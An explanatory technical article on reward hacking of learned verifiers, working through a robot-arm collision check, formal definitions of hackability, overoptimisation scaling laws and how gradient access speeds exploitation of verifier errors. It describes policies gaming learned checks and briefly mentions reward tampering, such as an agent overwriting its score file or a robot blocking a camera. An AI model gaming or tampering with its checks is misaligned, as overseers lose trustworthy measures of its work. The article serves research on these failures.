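# Reward hacking of learned, differentiable verifiers

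## What is a learned verifier, and what does it mean to hack one?

A learned verifier is a neural network trained to predict the verdicts of a test that decides whether an output is safe or correct. Engineers use the network when the test is too slow or costly to run while another model trains, or when its verdicts change too abruptly to train on. They train the other model to score well with the network. Reward hacking occurs when this score rises while the quality that the test would have measured falls. If the verifier is differentiable, its score has a slope with respect to its input, and training can follow that slope towards outputs that the network scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Researchers have measured reward hacking mostly in image generators, language models and control problems, rather than in deployed safety checks.

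### A robot arm and its collision check

Suppose a robot arm has to lift parts out of a bin without touching the bin, the table or itself. The *policy* is the model that proposes the arm's motions. Given a start and a goal, it outputs a sequence of joint angles. The *true check* is a detailed simulation of the proposed motion. It takes five minutes and returns yes if the arm avoids all collisions and no otherwise.

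At an assumed five minutes per check, checking a million motions for a training run would keep one computer busy for nine and a half years. Real collision checks are quicker, but computing time is still a problem in robotics. Geometric checkers compare the small triangles that make up a model of the arm with those of its surroundings. Zhi, Das and Yip (2021), in *DiffCo*, put the number of pairs to test at hundreds to tens of thousands for a single point along the path. A planner repeats these tests at every point and in between, which makes collision detection the most time-consuming operation in motion planning.

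Speed is one problem with the check. Another is that the standard training method, *gradient ascent*, cannot learn from it, even though its answers are always correct. Gradient ascent calculates how much a tiny increase in each of the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would raise the score. It then shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that raises the score fastest, and repeats. Suppose the arm's elbow has to pass over the rim of the bin, and hits it at any height below 30 centimetres. The check returns no at 20 centimetres and no again at 20.1 centimetres, so the slope is zero. The same is true at every other height except exactly 30 centimetres, where the answer jumps and the slope is undefined. Gradient ascent therefore has no slope to use in adjusting the parameters.

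This abruptness comes from how engineers build the checks, not from collisions themselves. *Differentiable Collision Detection for a Set of Convex Primitives* (Tracy, Howell and Manchester, 2022) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with the smallest factor by which two convex shapes must be scaled before they intersect, a number that has an exact derivative. Where nobody has found such a construction, a trained neural network can replace the check.

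To train a learned verifier, the engineers might draw 50,000 motions at random and run the true check on each, which would take a hundred computers under two days. They record a 1 for yes and a 0 for no, then train a network V to estimate the probability V(x) that the true check would return yes for a motion x. The usual penalty is binary cross-entropy, which is −log V(x) for a motion with label 1 and −log(1 − V(x)) for a motion with label 0. The penalty for a safe motion is about 0.11 if the network scores it at 0.9, and about 2.3 if the network scores it at 0.1. Training lowers the average penalty.

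Roboticists do much the same in practice. *Path Signatures for Diversity in Probabilistic Trajectory Optimisation* (2023) describes a network that predicts self-collision, trained on random joint configurations that the robot's own software labelled as colliding or not. *End-to-end deep learning-based framework for path planning and collision checking* (2023) describes one trained on short segments of motion labelled by an analytical checker. Zhi and colleagues use a kernel method instead of a neural network, and report that it often runs 10 to 100 times faster than the geometric check.

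The learned verifier, V, returns a score in a fraction of a second, and the score changes smoothly with the motion. V may return 0.08 with the elbow at 20 centimetres and 0.10 at 21 centimetres, so gradient ascent raises the elbow. But a high score no longer guarantees that the motion would pass the true check. V may agree closely with that check on motions like the 50,000 in its training data, but its output is an extrapolation on motions unlike them, which the literature calls *off-distribution*.

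Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed roughly 150 verifiers for robot policies and found this trade-off throughout. As verdicts become easier to produce and more frequent, a high score becomes weaker evidence that the task was done. A verifier used to sort recorded demonstrations needs only good average accuracy, because nobody made the demonstrations to score well on it. But if the verifier supplies a training reward, it needs to have "no exploitable region", because training searches for high scores and even a rare group of wrongly high scores may be enough to spoil it.

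The situation is similar outside robotics. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) describes verifiers as exact in mathematics and code but as proxies nearly everywhere else, where a rubric, a learned judge or a hand-built checker does the checking. This seems too generous for code. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) points out that a program can pass every available test and still fail on inputs that the tests omit. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.) *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* itself cites a finding that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, accept an incorrect patch.

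### Two ways to learn from a score

θ denotes the policy's parameters, and C(x) is 1 if motion x passes the true check and 0 if it fails. The *proxy reward*, which training raises, is the average of V(x) over the motions the policy produces. The *true reward* is the average of C(x) over the same motions, which here is the share that are free of collisions.

There are two common ways to turn V into a training signal. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys the mathematics of both, and *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) states each in one line.

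One is to differentiate through the verifier. The policy turns random noise z into a motion x(z, θ). A small change in θ changes the motion, and the change in the motion changes the score. Multiplying the two slopes gives the *pathwise gradient*:

∂/∂θ E[V(x(z, θ))] = E[ V′(x) · ∂x/∂θ ]

Here E is the average over the noise, V′(x) is the slope of the verifier at the motion x, and ∂x/∂θ is the effect of the parameter on the motion. In the elbow example, V′(x) is positive with respect to the elbow's height, so training increases every parameter that lifts the elbow.

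The other treats the verifier as a black box. The policy samples some motions, the verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring motions more probable. This is the *score-function gradient*, the form behind ordinary policy-gradient reinforcement learning:

∂/∂θ E[V(x)] = E[ V(x) · ∂/∂θ log p(x; θ) ]

where p(x; θ) is the probability that the policy produces x. The slope V′(x) does not appear, so the equation still holds when the score jumps. Schulman and colleagues note that the pathwise equation fails for a step function, which is what a yes-or-no check is. It follows that abruptness alone does not force anyone to use a learned verifier. If the collision check took a millisecond, the arm's engineers could train on it directly with the score-function gradient. At five minutes a verdict they cannot.

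### When is a verifier hackable?

Suppose the engineers save the arm's policy at two points in training and draw 100 motions from each version. For simplicity, we score each accepted motion as 1 and assume the verifier never rejects a safe one. The verifier accepts 82 of the early policy's motions, and 80 of those pass the true check. It accepts 95 of the late policy's motions, but only 60 of those pass. The average proxy reward has risen from 0.82 to 0.95, while the average true reward has fallen from 0.80 to 0.60.

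The difference is in the outputs that the verifier accepts but the true check would reject, which Moya and colleagues call *accepted errors*. These rose from 2 to 35. The verifier's scores alone make the late policy look like an improvement. Finding out that it isn't one requires an *audit*, which means running the true check on a sample of accepted motions.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this pattern its first formal definition. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that a move from π to π′ raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward:

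proxy(π′) > proxy(π) and true(π′) < true(π)

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The proxy is hackable because the worse policy gets the higher proxy reward. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no policy earns more proxy reward than another but less true reward, so omitting the kitchen does no harm, at least while the robot chooses among fixed lists of rooms.

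Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may also act at random, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all such policies only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value.

The argument is short if a policy can pick one of two other policies at random at the start and follow it throughout. If no policy is best under both rewards, or none is worst under both, the rewards already conflict. Otherwise, we can mix the best and worst policies, using the best with probability λ and the worst the rest of the time. Any third policy earns the same proxy reward as one of these mixtures, say the one with λ = 0.4, and the same true reward as another, say the one with λ = 0.6. The mixture with λ = 0.5 then earns more proxy reward than the third policy but less true reward. There is no such conflict only if the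 two values of λ are equal for every policy, in which case both rewards rank all policies the same way.

No one should expect a fitted network to rank all policies exactly as the true check does, so in this strict sense practically every learned verifier is hackable. That is less damning than it sounds. The definition concerns the existence of a bad pair of policies and not the chance that training will move from one to the other, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call it arguably too strict. It also counts harmless conflicts, such as a superb policy with a low proxy score that training would never discover. The practical questions are whether training reaches the accepted errors, how soon, and how much true reward it loses on the way. "Reward hacking" here therefore means the event itself, a rise in proxy reward accompanied by a fall in true reward. (Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed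 a definition that measures the loss against a reference policy.)

The term "hacking" does not imply intention. Gradient ascent on V will produce errors that V accepts, even in a policy that contains no representation of V. OpenAI uses a separate term, "reward-seeking", for a model that learns to pursue whatever its grader rewards.

### From monetary policy to machine learning

The idea is older than the field. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The same problem occurs in engineering. In 2002 Bird and Layzell described an evolutionary search that was meant to design an oscillator circuit but instead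 produced a radio, which picked up the oscillations of nearby computers.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made reward hacking a research problem for machine learning and classified its causes. One cause is Goodhart's law. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for using up bleach may pour the bleach down the drain. Another cause, closer to the case of the collision network, is that a learned reward over an input with very many dimensions may take pathologically high values along at least one of them, and a policy that finds this direction can exploit it. They also explained why anyone would train on such a reward. An overseer who would need hours to judge how well a robot has cleaned an office has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

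Reward hacking has remained a problem as models have improved. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning "becomes harder as models advance", and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. Anthropic was referring to training environments in general, which may include a learned verifier among other parts.

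### Wrong specification, misreading and tampering

An arm that scores 0.97 and then hits something may have got there in several ways, and the remedies differ.

The specification may be wrong. For example, if the simulation leaves out the arm's power cable, the true check can return yes even when the arm would snag the cable. The network also returns yes because it imitates the check accurately, so a more accurate network would not fix the problem. The engineers have to add the cable to the simulation.

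The simulation may instead include the cable and return "no" for this motion, while the network returns 0.97. The specification is then right, but the learned verifier approximates it incorrectly. This fault is the subject here, and it accounts for all the accepted errors in the example above.

Finally, the policy may tamper with the checker. The arm might knock the camera that films the scene, or a software agent might overwrite the file that holds its score. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) distinguish this *reward tampering* from *reward gaming*, which covers both wrong specifications and misreadings. A better reward model could in principle fix gaming, but tampering may require more secure software and hardware.

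The border between misreading and tampering is not sharp. Skalse and colleagues count tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and they mention a robot that tricked the reward model by placing itself between an object and the camera instead of grasping the object. One could say that the network misread the picture or that the robot interfered with it. Most cases are easier to sort if someone can run the true check. If the check returns yes and people still object to the motion, the specification is at fault. If it returns no where the network returned yes, and nothing has disturbed the network's inputs or code, the network has misread the motion.

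Most papers call all of this reward hacking, or *overoptimisation* when they emphasise how far training has optimised an imperfect score. "Verification space" is not an established term; here it means the space of outputs as the verifier represents and scores them. In that space, a motion that clears the rim of the bin by a centimetre can be very close to one that hits it.

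## Why does an accurate verifier become inaccurate once a policy trains on it?

A verifier's accuracy depends on the outputs used to measure it. The engineers who fitted V to 50,000 random arm motions can run the true check on a few thousand new random motions and find that V classifies 96% of them correctly. Training then moves the policy towards motions that V scores highly, which are not a random sample. V's accuracy on these motions could be anything from zero to 100%, even though V has not changed. Its calibration (whether nine in ten of the motions it scores at 0.9 are safe) can fail in the same way.

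This dependence exists even when no policy trains on the verifier. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed on three sets of programming problems that the false-positive rate of tests, meaning how often they accept wrong programs, varies with the model that wrote the programs and correlates with how often that model is right on its first attempt. A false-positive rate measured on one model's programs may therefore be wrong for another's.

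### A verifier that is right 96% of the time

Suppose an action is a single number a, such as how far the arm reaches to the right, with negative values for the left. The true safety margin is 1 − a², and an action is safe if its margin is at least 0, so the arm can safely reach up to 1 on either side. The learned verifier estimates the margin as 1 − a² + 0.1a⁴ and accepts an action if this estimate is at least 0. The engineers test it on actions spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5.

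The verdict changes where the estimate crosses zero. With u = a², this happens when 0.1u² − u + 1 = 0, which has solutions u = 1.127 and u = 8.873, or |a| = 1.06 and |a| = 2.98. Within the test range, the verifier errs only when |a| is between 1 and 1.06. These two strips have a combined width of 0.12 out of 3, so the error rate is about 4%. The verifier also accepts every value of a with |a| above 2.98, a region the engineers did not test.

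| Action a | True margin | Estimated margin | Verifier's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.76 | accept (right) |
| 1.03 | −0.06 | 0.05 | accept (wrong) |
| 2 | −3 | −1.4 | reject (right) |
| 3 | −8 | 0.1 | accept (wrong) |
| 4 | −15 | 10.6 | accept (wrong) |

Suppose a policy earns a reward for reaching further right as well as for the estimated margin. Its objective is a + 1 − a² + 0.1a⁴, with slope 1 − 2a + 0.4a³, which is zero at about −2.45, 0.53 and 1.92. With small steps, gradient ascent from any start between −2.45 and 1.92 settles near 0.53, where the true margin is 0.72. This is close to the action of 0.5 that training on the true margin would have reached. From a start above 1.92, the action moves right without limit, and from a start below −2.45 it moves left without limit. In both cases, the estimated margin eventually rises while the true margin falls.

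The problem starts at actions of 1.92, which the verifier still correctly rejects. There, its estimate of the margin falls by only about 1 per unit of reach, while the true margin falls by 3.8. The estimated decline no longer outweighs the reward for reaching further. Testing on a wider range of actions might not have revealed this, because the verifier is right 98% of the time on actions between −2.9 and 2.9, which looks like an improvement.

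Careful training succeeds from anywhere in the original test range, so a policy that starts near the data has some protection. A large step size can remove that protection. From a = 0, a step size of 0.1 takes the action to 0.1, then 0.18, and eventually to 0.53. A step size of 2 takes it to 2, then 2.4, then 5.9, and it never comes back. A step size of 2 is a poor choice anyway, since anything above about 1.2 fails to settle at 0.53, but with the true margin a bad step size would not have given the policy a high score for unsafe actions.

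The outcome also depends on how widely the policy explores. Suppose the policy samples actions from a bell curve centred on 0.53 and makes high-scoring ones more likely. An action has to reach about 2.54 to score higher than the action 0.53. With a standard deviation of 0.5, roughly one sample in 35,000 reaches 2.54; with a standard deviation of 1, about one in 45 does. An exhaustive search between −4 and 4 would pick 4 immediately. The verifier is 96% accurate on the test range in all these cases, so the engineers cannot use that figure to predict which outcome they will get.

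### Low average error, high regret

In supervised learning, a model with low error on enough training data will probably have low error on new data from the same distribution, but training a policy on the model's scores changes the distribution. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) study this problem in general. They use the term *error-regret mismatch* for cases where a learned reward has low average error but the policy that maximizes it has high regret. Regret is how much less true reward a policy gets than the best policy, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.

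"The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions" defines a data distribution D as safe, for an error tolerance ε and a regret limit L, if every learned reward with average error at most ε over D leads to a policy with regret below L. Its first theorem shows that if D gives some probability to every action in every situation, D is safe for a small enough ε.

The average error ε may have to be extremely small to guarantee a small loss of reward. Suppose a policy picks the single motion that the verifier scores highest, and true rewards range from 0 to 1. If that motion is worse than the best one, the verifier's errors on the two motions must add up to at least the reward lost. Each error is weighted in the average by the motion's probability under D, so the loss is at most ε divided by the smallest probability in D. With a million equally likely motions, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires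 an average error below one ten-millionth. Fluri and colleagues prove a bound with the same dependence on the smallest probability for sequences of decisions, and show that it is tight up to a constant factor.

If the engineers fix ε in advance, as they would in practice, the result reverses. D is unsafe whenever there is a bad policy whose actions D rarely contains. A learned reward can be correct everywhere except on those actions, which it scores just above the best. If they make up 0.1% of the data, this adds only about 0.001 to the average error, but it makes the bad policy optimal. In the paper's example, a chatbot should refuse dangerous requests. Its reward model was trained on many harmful answers and scores them low, but perhaps none of them had a cat emoji in place of every space.

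Collecting better data does not always help. Suppose there are 200 non-overlapping styles of harmful answer. In any data distribution, at least one style makes up no more than 0.5% of the data. If the verifier is allowed an error rate ε of 1%, it can misjudge every answer in that style and stay within the limit, so no data distribution is safe.

Regularising the policy, by penalising it for moving away from a reference policy, does not remove the problem. A small enough average error still gives a guarantee if the data cover everything, but for a fixed error the guarantee fails if some bad behaviour is rare enough. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. Suppose β is 0.1, a harmful output has true reward 0 and a reference probability of one in a million, and all other outputs score at most 1. The harmful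 output takes at least half the probability once its score reaches about 2.4. If the training data come from the reference policy, this scoring error adds only 0.0000024 to the average error. A rarer harmful output would add even less, because its weight in the average falls in proportion to its probability, while the score it needs rises only logarithmically.

Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the verifier is a *reward model* fitted to people's choices between pairs of outputs. The calculation requires scores with no upper limit, which these reward models have. The arm's V returns a probability, which can't reach 2.4, so a KL penalty would restrain the arm's policy more.

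These theorems cover the worst case, so one bad reward function is enough to make D unsafe, even if no real training run would learn it. The paper offers its results only as weak evidence about current methods. It also gives an exact test for safety without regularisation, a set of linear inequalities that D must satisfy, but computing them requires the true reward. Still, the theorems identify the right quantity to worry about, which is the largest error. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) bounds the regret of a policy that always takes the top-scoring action by the largest error over the available actions. In the arm's-reach example, the average error on the test range is 0.10 and the largest is 0.51, but at a = 4, outside that range, the error is 25.6.

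A verifier can become inaccurate even if its training data are unlimited. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a network too simple to match the true reward everywhere will fit it best where the data are. They demonstrated this with actions in a two-dimensional square, a bumpy true reward and a reward model with four hidden units. The model ranked pairs of actions well for the initial policy. As the policy changed, the model's accuracy dropped quickly, and the true reward rose and then fell. When they refitted the model to the same data, giving more weight to actions that the current policy favoured, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

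Their language-model results are less clear evidence for this explanation. On a summarisation task, the method raised the share of summaries that a larger reward model preferred to the reference text from 62.9% to 73.6%, but they also moved the reference point of the KL penalty in each round. In a separate single-run comparison, that change alone raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. They also raised the weights to the power 0.001, which made them almost equal.

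Studies of reward model accuracy are consistent with the theory. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites two other studies in which more accurate reward models did not always produce stronger language models.

### The overoptimisation curves

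In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model policy can move before the true reward falls. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels.

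They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n* selection, which leaves the policy's parameters alone, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the distance from the initial policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that the gold reward R followed two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

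reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, so it starts at zero. The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method. α describes how much the gold reward rises per unit of distance early on, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes that gain.

The slope of the first curve is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is a gain of 1.25 at d = 2.5. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Best-of-n is a slow way to ruin a policy, at least with a proxy this good. (The second curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). It has an infinite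 slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to the start, as the authors note.)

Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise. If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, the true reward rises only half as much as the proxy reward, but it keeps rising. This kind of error lowers α. The true reward falls only if the relationship between proxy and true reward weakens or reverses as outputs become more extreme. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but not beyond it. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to this second kind of error. β fell smoothly as the proxy got larger, which fits with larger reward models being more robust off-distribution.

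The best-of-n curve deserves to be taken seriously because its form, which was chosen from data with n up to 1,000, also fit data with n up to 60,000. The gold reward of a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as that of one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner. More training data improved the proxies, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

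The evidence for the logarithm in the second curve is weaker. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve fitted well for methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, but a quadratic in d, the same shape as the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. Values of d also aren't comparable across methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in reward, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. Finally, the "true" reward in these experiments was a neural network of the same general design as the proxies. A network trained to imitate a simulation of a robot arm might err in quite different ways.

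### What newer work has confirmed and revised

The same rise and fall occurs when answers can be checked exactly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied best-of-n to GSM8K, a set of school math problems with known answers, and found that accuracy rose, then fell, as n increased.

But the curve need not have this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a proxy overstates every reward by the same amount. The proxy still ranks all outputs correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Optimisation does harm only if the errors are concentrated among the outputs it favours. Suppose that, ordered by the verifier's score, the bottom half of a policy's outputs are bad, the next 49% are good and the top 1% are bad. A verifier that accepts the top half is right on 99% of outputs. The highest-scoring of n outputs is good if none of them is in the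 top 1% and at least one is above the bottom half, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ. This is 49% for a single output, 93% for the best of 6, 37% for the best of 100 and almost zero for the best of 1,000.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four possible shapes for the true reward, which may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state that best-of-n can produce no others for any bounded, non-negative true reward. That seems too strong. Suppose the only good outputs are those between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the verifier's score and those between the 98th and 99th. The chance of a good output is then 11% for n = 1, falls to 7% for n = 6, rises to 25% for n = 70 and then falls towards zero. The claim does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the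 verifier's score increases. In that case, anyone with true scores for a sample of outputs can estimate the best n in advance, as their method does.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the true-reward curves depend on the number of comparisons used to fit the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

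The argument assumes that each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws is about σ√(2 log m) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so on average no policy that learns from them can do better than the best of 2M draws. A policy with a divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K), which is roughly the gain from the best of eᴷ draws. The lower of the two limits applies. The second limit also explains the initial rise in the older curves, since d = √K.

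The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify increasing K by only about 2.3. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 also raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over exactly that range of data, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. However, plain log M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √log M when the labels for that proxy were noisy. The experiments are therefore strong evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but weaker evidence for the square root. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one.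 The law predicts the height of the peak, but not how steeply the gold reward falls after it.

Another way to optimize the policy further is to keep collecting data from it as it changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a distance d into k rounds, with a fresh reward model in each, should add βd log k to the final reward if α and β stay the same. The second round would then add 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed but not closed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. This resembles the predicted diminishing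 returns but does not directly test the formula, because the most reliable version of the method restarted from the original policy in every round and pooled the data from all rounds so far.

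## What does access to the verifier's gradient add?

Gradient training follows the slope of the verifier's score, so the slope of an error can matter more than its size. Let T(x) be the true safety margin of an output x and e(x) the verifier's error, so that V(x) = T(x) + e(x). Differentiating gives

V′(x) = T′(x) + e′(x)

A policy that follows V′ increases the sum of the true margin T and the verifier's error e. In the arm's-reach example, T = 1 − a² and e = 0.1a⁴, with slopes −2a and 0.4a³. At a reach of 1, the slopes are −2 and 0.4, so the verifier's gradient still favors a shorter reach, but too weakly. The slopes cancel at a = √5, or about 2.24. Beyond that, the estimated margin rises while the true margin keeps falling.

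This split is useful only if T has a nonzero slope. If T were the yes-or-no check, its slope would be zero almost everywhere, and all of V′ would count as error, including the part that correctly lifts the elbow over the rim of the bin.

A policy that learns only from scores also optimizes the verifier V, including its errors, so access to the gradient adds no new errors to V. It could make the policy reach existing errors sooner or lose more true reward for the same gain in proxy reward. The evidence is better for the first effect.

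### Small errors with steep slopes

An accuracy test measures the size of the verifier's error e but not its slope. Suppose e(x) = δ sin(x/δ²). This error never exceeds δ, but its slope, (1/δ) cos(x/δ²), can be as large as 1/δ. At δ = 0.01, the error is at most 0.01 and its slope is up to 100. If the true margin has a slope of 1, the verifier's slope ranges from −99 to 101 and has the wrong sign at almost half of all values of x.

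If the error is at most δ everywhere, the output that V scores highest has a true margin within 2δ of the best, here 0.02, however steep this ripple is. The ripple is more likely to stall training than to make a bad output score highest. V has a peak roughly every 0.0006 units, and gradient ascent with very small steps stops at the nearest one. Larger steps are more dangerous because they can move x far outside the verifier's training data, where the error may be much larger than 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, for example, a slope of 100 moves x by 10 units.

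Steepness may also be a sign that the reward model is inaccurate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives a connection between the flatness of an optimum and the reward model's accuracy there, and uses it to steer training towards flatter regions.

### Many small errors that add up

The verifier's slopes become more dangerous when an output has many coordinates. A colour image 58 pixels square has about 10,000. Suppose the verifier's error is linear, with 10,000 weights that are each 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every coordinate by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the error by 0.0001 per coordinate, or 1.0 in total. If the directions are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the total change is typically about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

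The move that uses the gradient changes the score a hundred times as much as the random move of the same length. This ratio is the square root of the number of coordinates, so it would be a thousand for an output with a million coordinates. An engineer who tests the verifier by adding random noise to safe outputs would see almost no effect.

The idea comes from research on *adversarial examples*. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make image classifiers give wrong answers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2014 that the sum of many tiny linear effects is enough to explain this. Their attack moves every pixel by the same small amount, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient for that pixel.

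Training a policy differs from this attack in two ways. First, an attacker can change each pixel freely, but a policy can only produce what its parameters allow. The pathwise gradient multiplies V′(x) by ∂x/∂θ, which removes any direction in x that no parameter change can produce. A policy that outputs a few joint angles can therefore produce far fewer adversarial patterns than an image generator. Second, an attacker needs to fool the classifier on only one picture, whereas a change to the policy's parameters affects many outputs. Training therefore favours verifier errors that raise the score on many of them, such as consistently overrating a certain texture.

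### Two estimates of the same slope

Suppose a policy outputs x = μ + σz, where training adjusts μ, z is drawn from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the amount of noise. Both methods draw z many times, compute x each time and average a quantity over the draws. The pathwise method averages the verifier's slope, V′(x). The score-function method subtracts the average score from the verifier's score V(x), multiplies the difference by z/σ and averages the results, so μ moves right if draws to its right tend to score above average.

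Averaged over enough draws, a policy-gradient estimate that uses only the verifier's scores converges to the same value as one that uses the verifier's gradient. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, state this for any policy that adds noise of a fixed shape to a mean output, provided the reward is differentiable and the noise density vanishes at its boundaries. Integration by parts turns one formula into the other. With enough draws per update, a policy would therefore exploit the verifier's errors equally fast with either method.

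(Language models are mostly outside this comparison. They choose each token from a fixed vocabulary, and as Asadulaev and colleagues note, the pathwise route breaks at this sampling step. Ordinary reinforcement learning on text uses the score-function gradient, so access to the verifier's gradient matters mainly for images, designs and continuous control.)

Both methods also smooth the verifier by averaging over the policy's noise. With σ = 0.001, this averaging shrinks the ripple's effect on the expected slope by a factor of more than 10²¹. But the pathwise method needs far more draws to average out the ripple. To estimate a true slope of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, it needs about 500,000 draws, because each draw returns a slope between −99 and 101, while the score-function method needs about 5,200. Without the ripple, the pathwise method needs only one draw, and the score-function method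 needs about 200.

According to Schulman and colleagues, the variance of the score-function gradient increases with the number of sampled dimensions, often linearly, while the pathwise gradient has high variance if the function is rough. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (2024) addresses roughness in image rewards by adding tiny noise to the predicted image and averaging the reward's gradient over three noisy copies.

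In the example with 10,000 weights, the verifier is smooth and the pathwise method has the advantage. A step of length 1 along the pathwise gradient raises the score by 1.0. A step of the same length along a score-function estimate from 100 draws raises it by only about 0.1, because the estimate is mostly noise. With 10,000 draws, the gain is about 0.7. This noise is the main reason the score-function method is slower to exploit a verifier.

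However, it also learns everything else more slowly. Suppose the true margin rises with a slope of 1 along one further coordinate, the same slope as the error's. A pathwise step of length 1 then adds about 0.71 to both the true margin and the error, while a score-function step based on 100 draws adds about 0.07 to each. If both policies train until they reach the same proxy reward, they gain the same amount of error. In this example, gradient access changes the speed of exploitation but not the share of the proxy reward that comes from errors.

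Real training runs may differ in that share too, because they rarely use the two methods on the same random process. Pathwise training of an image generator often removes the noise from sampling, which also removes the smoothing. Score-function training commonly uses *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which clips the objective to discourage changes of more than a set amount to a sampled output's probability in a single update. Clipping does not limit the total change over many updates.

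Sampling can also find errors that following the slope would miss. In the arm's-reach example, widely spread samples can land on the high scores beyond 2.54, which small steps along the slope from zero never reach.

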